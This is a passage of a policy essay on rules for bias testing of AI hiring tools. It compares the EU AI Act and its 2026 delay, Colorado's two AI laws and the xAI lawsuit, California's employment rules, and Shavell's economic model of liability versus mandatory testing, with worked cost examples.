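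The Act requires outside assessment of some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. A developer can avoid it only by fully applying official standards. The assessor gets access to the training and test data, can run its own tests and, as a last resort, can examine the model. ORCAA had far less access when it audited HireVue. Legislators could extend the requirement to hiring tools, but the developer would still choose its own assessor, so the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat would remain.

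Without an outside assessor, much depends on how often regulators request and check the documentation. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request it through the regulator. A rejected applicant cannot request it, but might persuade one of these bodies to do so.

### How technical standards could fill the gaps

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. A developer that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

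A standard could therefore settle questions that the Act leaves open. It could require a separate test for each job, a significance test and a count of applicants who did not state their ethnicity, all of which would have improved New York's audits. Or it could only require the developer to have a procedure for considering bias, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. A developer could then gain the presumption of conformity without showing that its tool treats groups similarly.

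If the standards organisations miss their deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". A developer that departs from these must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission can therefore correct a weak standard, but only if it is willing to overrule the experts it asked to write it.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

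European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so developers face fewer obstacles when testing for those. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, widens an exception for bias testing. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to developers of other AI systems, if they meet these conditions:

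- Other data, including invented or anonymised records, would not be good enough.
- The company limits how it can reuse the data, secures them, and controls and documents who has access.
- Nobody outside the company receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- The company records why it needed the data.

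The ban on outside access is hard to reconcile with an independent audit. It also seems to rule out the alternative that Xin and colleagues describe, in which a trusted third party holds people's demographic data and runs the test. Deletion protects people's privacy, but a gap between groups can return when the applicants change, and the company would then have to collect the data again. The permission also does not require anyone to answer a question about their ethnicity.

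The permission already applies, so developers can start testing before they have to. The amendment states that it does not require deployers, or developers of systems that are not high-risk, to test.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

The high-risk duties were due to apply to hiring and credit systems on 2 August 2026, but the amendment took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, by a year to 2 August 2028.

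The legislators justified the delay mainly on the grounds that the standards and guidance were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Developers would have had to prove compliance without an agreed way of doing so, at a much higher cost than expected. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that industry and member states had raised these concerns before the Commission proposed the change in November 2025.

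The delay hurts applicants, because for another 16 months the Act will not require anyone to examine a hiring tool for bias. Many tools may be exempt for much longer, because the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. The amendment makes clear that one lawful sale before the deadline exempts later sales of the same model. A developer that first sells a tool in November 2027 could then keep selling it to new customers for years without examining it for bias, as long as the design stays the same. Under the original deadline, the first sale would have had to come before August 2026. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

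This loophole may matter less for software that developers often rebuild, but it gives them a reason not to change old models. It is also unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change to its design.

New York's audits began without standards for test data, which gives some support to the argument for waiting. But the city postponed enforcement twice and still started with a flawed metric. The extra time will help only if the standards organisations and the Commission use it to settle how developers should measure bias. By August 2031, the Commission must assess how well authorities have enforced the Act.

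### Colorado's first AI Act

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was the American law closest to the EU's approach. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. Companies would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems.

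A duty of reasonable care sets no numerical limit, so the call-centre developer would not have broken the law simply because its tool had an impact ratio of 0.73. But if the developer had never compared the tool's results for men and women, or had found the gap and ignored it, the attorney general could have argued that it was careless. The standard can cover very different systems, but a company cannot be sure in advance how much testing is enough.

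Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but objected that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent, whereas discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct. His objection understates existing law, because disparate-impact claims have not required proof of intent since *Griggs* in 1971. Businesses objected to the risk-management and impact-assessment duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Legislators could not agree on amendments to the Act and instead postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026.

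### The xAI lawsuit and federal pressure on the states

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general to block the Act. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), xAI's main arguments are that the Act compels speech, discriminates between viewpoints, burdens interstate trade, is too vague, and denies people equal protection of the laws.

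Two weeks later, the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. The Justice Department (2026) argues that the Act violates equal protection because it requires companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the department predicts that companies will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

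The Office of Legal Counsel later made much the same argument about Title VII. Burrows replied that a better test can fix a gap, and that reply applies here too. Colorado's exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" was harder to defend, because the state would have had to explain why it could permit some discrimination by race in a law against discrimination.

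Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) links the intervention to an executive order of December 2025, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and to a federal framework for AI legislation proposed in March 2026. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), the intervention appears to be the federal government's first attempt since the order to have a state AI law struck down. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government needs a court to strike it down or Congress to override it.

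If a court accepted the equal-protection argument, the ruling could threaten any state law that makes employers or lenders liable for unintentional gaps between groups, whether or not the law concerns AI. That includes the California law on which the plaintiffs in the Workday case partly rely. A law that only requires companies to tell people about their software would be at much less risk.

No court has ruled on any of this. On 24 April the two sides asked the court to approve a pause in enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved it on 27 April. Colorado rewrote the law soon afterwards.

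### What remains in Colorado from January 2027

The replacement, SB 26-189, passed within two weeks of its introduction, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the duties that will apply from 1 January 2027 to software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, education or public benefits:

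| Duty | What a rejected applicant gains | What the applicant still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice when a person encounters the system | Knowledge that software is involved | Any sign of whether it disadvantages a group |
| Explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision | A plain description of the software's role | Information on how it treated other applicants |
| Access to personal data, and correction of errors | A way to fix a wrong date or qualification | A remedy for accurate data that acts as a proxy |
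| Human review on request | A second look by a person | Any change for people who do not ask |
| Records for at least three years | Evidence that a court or the attorney general may later obtain | A bias test among those records, unless the company chose to run one |

Notice and explanation would help applicants like those in the Workday case, who had to guess whether software had rejected them. But they do not reveal a gap in outcomes between groups, and human review would barely reduce one. Suppose the call-centre tool recommends 55% of 1,000 men and 40% of 1,000 women. If a tenth of those rejected ask for a review and half of them succeed, the rates rise to about 57% and 43%, and the impact ratio rises only from 0.73 to 0.75. Reviewers who see the original score may also tend to agree with it.

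Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations. This could discourage testing, because a developer may have to disclose a gap it finds but has nothing to report if it never looks. However, the Act voids contract clauses that make somebody else pay for a company's own discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026). A developer therefore cannot use its contracts to pass that liability on to employers, which gives it more reason to find bias before a claimant does. The Act also sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases, but it creates no new right to sue.

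The attorney general will enforce the Act, but until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The Act's duties may also go unenforced for the first months of 2027. Under the April agreement, which covers any replacement law passed in the same session, the attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after the ruling. xAI has 28 days to make the request once the state has adopted its rules, which are due by 1 January. The court's docket showed no request by mid-November.

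The two sides disagree about whether Colorado gave up too much. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Acts, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been ahead of his time. Businesses preferred a law that required fewer assessments. Civil-rights advocates have defended disparate-impact law on the ground that unjustified barriers can harm people even when nobody intends it. On that view, the first Act was better aimed, because it would have made companies look for such barriers, whereas the second mainly requires companies to tell people that software judged them. Businesses can fairly reply that nobody had shown the assessments would find or remove bias. Colorado repealed the first Act before any company had to comply, so the assessments were never tested there.

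### California makes testing count in court

California's employment rules on automated decisions, in force since 1 October 2025, reward bias testing without requiring it. They confirm that an employer breaks the law if it discriminates through software, and they make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant in a dispute. The court can consider how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded.

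An employer does not break California's AI employment rules merely by never testing, but it has a weaker defence if somebody sues. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025) therefore overstates the rules by saying that they "require" testing. Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025) is more accurate in advising employers that a bias audit can help.

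California's approach has a practical advantage over New York's. A New York employer can satisfy the law with an audit of pooled or invented data, but in California a claimant can attack such an audit as irrelevant to the employer's own applicants. California employers must also keep their records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, according to Akin Gump's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). The EU requires employers to keep logs for only six months. But the incentive to audit in California depends on employers expecting a lawsuit, and few rejected applicants have enough information to bring one.

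California's privacy regulator has separate rules that are closer to Colorado's new Act. From January 2027, businesses that use software to replace human judgement in hiring and other important decisions must tell people beforehand and explain its use on request. People can opt out, with exceptions. For example, an employer can refuse an opt-out for a hiring tool that works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, which gives the employer some reason to check the tool for discrimination.

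The employment rules may also make it harder for companies to keep their tests secret. In the Workday case, attorney-client privilege protected the company's bias-testing data. A company that wants to rely on its tests in court will normally have to let the other side examine them. If it keeps them privileged, the claimant can point to the lack of evidence of testing.

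## When testing in advance does better than liability afterwards

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) is the standard economic comparison of safety rules, which apply before anyone gets hurt, and liability, the legal duty to compensate people afterwards. Shavell wrote about accidents, but biased software raises a similar problem. A company can spend money to make harm less likely, and if it does not, most of the harm falls on other people. Four factors determine which approach works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

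### Shavell's four factors

Liability has an advantage in that companies usually know more than a regulator about their own operations. Under liability, each company can decide how much care its situation needs, whereas a regulator that cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for all. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the best single standard suits a company that poses an average risk, so safer companies spend too much on prevention and riskier ones too little.

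The developer of a biased tool probably knows best how to repair it, but may not know that it needs repair until somebody tests it. The victims know even less. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) explains that liability uses what victims know, so it has an advantage when they naturally see how the harm came about. A pedestrian knows that a car hit her, but a woman rejected by the call-centre tool does not know that it marks women down. This factor therefore favours a law that requires the developer to measure the bias but lets it choose the repair.

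Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that it could never pay for. Large employers and developers can probably pay, so for them this is a weak reason to require testing. But a start-up with $5 million in assets can rank millions of applicants, and so could cause more harm than it can pay for. Making employers liable as well would help, because they can refuse to buy untested tools. Insurance could also help if insurers charged less to cover tested tools, but it would weaken the incentive to test if insurers could not tell which tools had been tested.

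The strongest argument for mandatory testing is that people harmed by discrimination may be unlikely to sue. *Lex Reformatica* (2026) notes that opaque software makes it hard for job candidates to learn that they have a claim. Katyal quotes a lawyer in a case about job advertisements that employers could show only to men: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Even applicants who find out may each have lost too little to justify the cost of suing. They may also struggle to work out whom to sue because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, several companies can share responsibility for one AI system.

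Liability costs less to run than mandatory testing when harm is rare, because legal costs arise only when somebody sues, whereas a mandate makes every company pay for tests. But Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

### A worked example

Shavell's model combines the first three factors. Let x be what a company spends on preventing harm, h the size of the harm if it occurs, and p(x) the chance that it occurs, which falls as x rises. Let q be the chance of a successful lawsuit if harm occurs, and y the company's assets.

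Cost to society = x + p(x) × h

Cost to the company under liability = x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The company pays for the harm only if somebody wins a lawsuit, and it can never pay more than it owns.

Suppose the call-centre tool will do $10 million of harm to applicants unless the developer spends $2 million on testing and repair, which would remove the bias completely. If the chance of a successful lawsuit is 10%, a developer that does nothing can expect to pay 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Testing and repair would cost twice as much, so the developer has no financial reason to test, although doing both would leave society $8 million better off.

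Liability alone could solve this if the chance of a successful lawsuit rose above 20%. Courts could also multiply the damages by 1/q, as Shavell suggests for cases where wrongdoers often escape. Here they would award $100 million, so the developer would pay the full $10 million on average. But Title VII does not allow punitive damages for disparate impact, and a developer with $5 million could not pay such an award.

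Mandatory testing is less attractive when few tools are biased. Suppose 100 developers must each spend $500,000 on a test, and repairing a biased tool costs another $1.5 million.

| Biased tools among the 100 | Share of them that testing finds and developers repair | Cost of tests and repairs | Harm prevented | Gain or loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | $200 million | $1,000 million | +$800 million |
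| 10 | All | $65 million | $100 million | +$35 million |
| 10 | Half | $57.5 million | $50 million | −$7.5 million |
| 3 | All | $54.5 million | $30 million | −$24.5 million |

With perfect tests, the mandate breaks even when about six tools in 100 are biased. If developers find and repair only half of the biased tools, the break-even point rises to about 12 in 100. The mandate also adds little if lawsuits are already likely to succeed, because developers would then test voluntarily. If ten tools in 100 are biased and tests are perfect, a developer that does not know whether its own tool is biased would test voluntarily once the chance of a successful lawsuit exceeded 65%.

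Nobody knows the real values well enough to settle the matter this way. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten of the pymetrics positions they could test, but some of those gaps may be justified. The size of the harm is also disputable. An employer that wrongly rejects one person usually hires another, so a strict dollar count would subtract the second person's gain from the first person's loss. But discrimination law treats unequal treatment itself as a wrong, and assigning that wrong a dollar value is a moral judgement.

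### Why Shavell prefers to use both

In Shavell's model, combining regulation and liability usually works best. Every company meets a minimum standard, and the riskier ones do more because they fear lawsuits. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without liability, which saves the safer companies money. If lawsuits are very unlikely, however, liability adds nothing to regulation.

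Mandatory testing can make liability more effective against biased software by producing evidence that raises the chance of a lawsuit, which the model treats as fixed. Suppose the call-centre developer has to test and finds the bias, but no rule makes it act. With a 10% chance of a successful lawsuit, the $1.5 million repair costs more than the $1 million the developer expects to pay in damages. If claimants can see the result and their chance of winning rises above 15%, the repair becomes cheaper. A testing law without a pass mark, like New York's, could therefore reduce bias if the results were reported honestly to people who could use them.

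Liability also covers harms that a test misses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated rules cannot reliably anticipate problems that appear only in use, such as a gap that opens when an employer raises its cut-off. The EU considered an AI liability directive to help victims prove their cases, but never adopted it.

### Algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove

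A manager who rejects a woman may lie about the reason or may not know it. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision, provided that the company keeps the right records. Reading the code is not enough, because the only way to know what a program will do is to run it. But an expert who has the training data, the prediction target, the available inputs, the training procedure and the finished model can run experiments that are impossible with a human manager:

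- Run a paired test on the finished model.
- Train a new model to predict another outcome for which the company has data, and compare the gaps between groups.
- Repeat the company's own training and check whether its model is much less accurate than it should be, which could reveal tampering.
- Train a model on invented data in which Black applicants are more productive than White ones, and see whether it still prefers White applicants.

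These experiments can show how much of a gap comes from the prediction target, the inputs or the training, and how much reflects pre-existing differences between the groups. They also help assess an employer's claim of business necessity, because an expert can calculate how much predicted performance the employer would lose for each reduction in the gap, instead of relying on the employer's word that any change would be too costly.

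Records can also expose a false excuse. Suppose a company trains a model to predict punctuality, the model disadvantages women, and the company says it values punctuality most. If years of its performance reviews hardly mention punctuality, the claimants have strong evidence that the explanation is untrue.

The argument depends on records existing. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect. Some systems retrain so often that nobody stores the version used for a particular decision, and vendors may keep their models secret to protect the models' value. Storage also costs money. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that after the 2008 financial crisis, US law required firms to keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market, and they expect companies could automate storage for algorithms at reasonable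 cost.

A useful record-keeping duty would therefore cover more than the final scores. The developer would have to keep each version of the model and the data behind it, and the employer would have to keep the applications, the cut-off and any decisions where a recruiter overruled the software. The duty would also have to make each of them hand over its records, because in the Workday case the developer had no right to demand its customers' applicant data. Both would have to keep their records for years, far longer than the EU's six-month minimum for employers' logs, because a case like Mobley's can take that long.

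Keeping records is cheaper than testing, and it preserves evidence that a later investigator can test in new ways. But rejected applicants don't learn from it that anything is wrong, so someone still has to look at the records before there is a complaint. That is the main reason to combine a duty to keep records with mandatory tests or random inspections.

### What compliance costs

There is no reliable public estimate of the cost of a bias test alone. The available figures cover broader laws and mostly come from people with an interest in the result.

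Renda, Arroyo and colleagues produced the main study for the EU's AI Act, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, for the European Commission as it prepared the law. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, reported in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that a developer with no quality-management system (the documented procedures the Act requires) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

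The Center for Data Innovation reached a much more alarming result from the same study. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost to a small or medium-sized business at up to €400,000 for a high-risk system. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies. CEPS objected that Mueller had probably applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. The study had assumed that the main duties would cover only about 10% of systems, and that many companies already did part of what the Act required. Applying the 10% assumption alone would reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion.

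CEPS was defending its own work, and its assumptions are also open to question. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, disputed the 10% figure in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports another dispute, in which Mueller counted the cost of a quality-management system, while Commission staff left it out because they believed most AI companies already had one.

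More recently, the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, estimated an annual operating cost of €300,000, according to *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine that criticises the Act. The piece also cites a certification cost of more than €200,000, which developers of hiring tools can avoid because the Act lets them assess their own tools.

California's figures are lower. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* estimates that its rules on automated decisions will cost 5,233 firms $448 million over ten years, or about $8,600 a year each. Outside economists prepared the original assessment, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024). The agency then revised the figures, relying partly on its own "knowledge and expertise", and it had an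 interest in showing that its rules were affordable. The rules mainly require firms to give people notice, explanations and a way to opt out, so the estimate does not measure the cost of a bias audit.

The agency's separate rules on risk assessments add $621 million. The agency cut their cost partly by no longer requiring companies to identify certain safeguards for accuracy and against discrimination, so the rules may do less about bias. It expects $282 billion in benefits from the whole package, but that figure includes only avoided losses from cybercrime, not the value of reducing discrimination.

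### Testing the objections to mandates

The argument that mandates burden small firms is strongest for small developers. If a developer spends €193,000 on new procedures, the cost is €19,300 per customer with ten customers and €193 with a thousand. Requiring every employer to test can also be wasteful, because an employer with 20 applicants a year learns almost nothing from its own selection rates. But it would be a mistake to exempt companies by number of staff, since a developer with 20 employees can affect more applicants than a large employer. An exemption would be better based on the number of people assessed with the software.

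New York City partly supports the claim that a mandate keeps a poor metric in place, because it still had its median-based test in 2026 despite an early warning. But not specifying a metric can lead to weak tests, as it did at some US lenders. A regulator could instead set a metric for three years and renew it only after reviewing the evidence.

The evidence for box-ticking is stronger. Gerchick and colleagues note that even some auditors who carried out New York's audits have argued that the audits do not fully evaluate hiring tools. Black and colleagues cite earlier research on discrimination and privacy law in which companies often adopted procedures for show instead of changing their behaviour. That can happen under liability too, when a company writes a policy mainly to impress a court. In Gujarat, changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked made them report much more honestly,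 so box-ticking is partly a result of how audits are designed, at least where the rules clearly define what to measure.

Mandates may also drive firms away from useful tools. The direct evidence is thin, since only one company told Wright and colleagues that it avoided such tools for jobs in New York. Whether avoiding them is a loss depends on what replaces them. Kleinberg and colleagues describe research on New York decisions about jailing people before trial. An algorithm that ranked defendants' risk more accurately than judges did could in principle have reduced the number in jail by 42% without increasing crime, and Black and Hispanic people would have benefited most. This estimate comes from past cases, not an actual reform, but it shows how abandoning a good tool could hurt the groups the law is meant to protect. Liability can have the same effect, because companies that cannot predict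 what a court will require may be too cautious.

### Combining the remedies

A safe harbour gives a company legal protection if it tests, so it has less reason to fear that testing will create evidence for claimants. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that meeting a safety standard should sometimes end liability and sometimes only reduce the penalties. Reduced penalties seem better for bias, because under complete immunity applicants harmed by bias that a test missed would get no compensation. The protection should also depend on the company fixing the problems its tests find. Otherwise it could document a large disparity, leave it in place and be safer from lawsuits than before.

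Even complete immunity would not lead the developer in the worked example to test, because testing and repair cost $2 million and immunity would save only the $1 million it expected to pay in damages. A safe harbour therefore has the most effect on companies that already expect lawsuits and does little about harm that nobody notices.

Another combination requires companies to test themselves under a regulator's supervision. In what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, a company writes its own rules, and the regulator approves them and punishes violations. The call-centre developer might propose comparing men and women for each job every quarter, and the regulator might also insist on a comparison by age. This uses the developer's knowledge and avoids a single metric for everyone. Bank examinations come close to this model.

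Enforced self-regulation still depends on a regulator with enough staff and the will to use them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* budgets an additional $129,035 in ongoing costs to handle complaints and companies' filings under the new rules, which cover 52,326 businesses. That is about $2.50 per business, which is enough to receive the filings but not to check many of them. Political support can also disappear, as it did when the CFPB stopped examining lenders for disparate impact.

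A central register would let outsiders see who tests and what they find. Mortgage lending has a similar system under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which makes lenders report and publish data on individual loans. Black and colleagues explain that claimants and regulators can use this data to look for discrimination. A register of hiring tools could list each tool and job, with the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group. Regulators could then choose whom to inspect without waiting for complaints. In the worked example, the developer would have a reason to test if the register raised the chance of a successful lawsuit above 20%.

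A register does not correct bad data or require anyone to reduce a gap. The mortgage disclosure data matter because other laws forbid discrimination, which the disclosure law does not. A register of hiring tools would likewise need inspections to catch false entries and a law that lets people challenge unjustified gaps.

Scaling testing duties to the stakes reduces the cost of testing software that can do little harm. In the worked example, a rule that treats every tool alike could require spending $2 million to prevent $100,000 of harm. The EU's high-risk list and lenders' risk ratings for their models are attempts to avoid this. A regulator could require a simple internal test for a tool that ranks a few hundred people a year, and an independent audit for one that ranks millions or decides who receives public benefits.

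Assigning each system to a tier is difficult, and a developer saves money by describing its product as minor. Tiers based on the number of people affected and the decision at stake would be harder to evade than New York's rule, which depends on how much a recruiter relies on the score. They would still miss a rarely used tool that seriously harms a few people, who would have to rely on a lawsuit.
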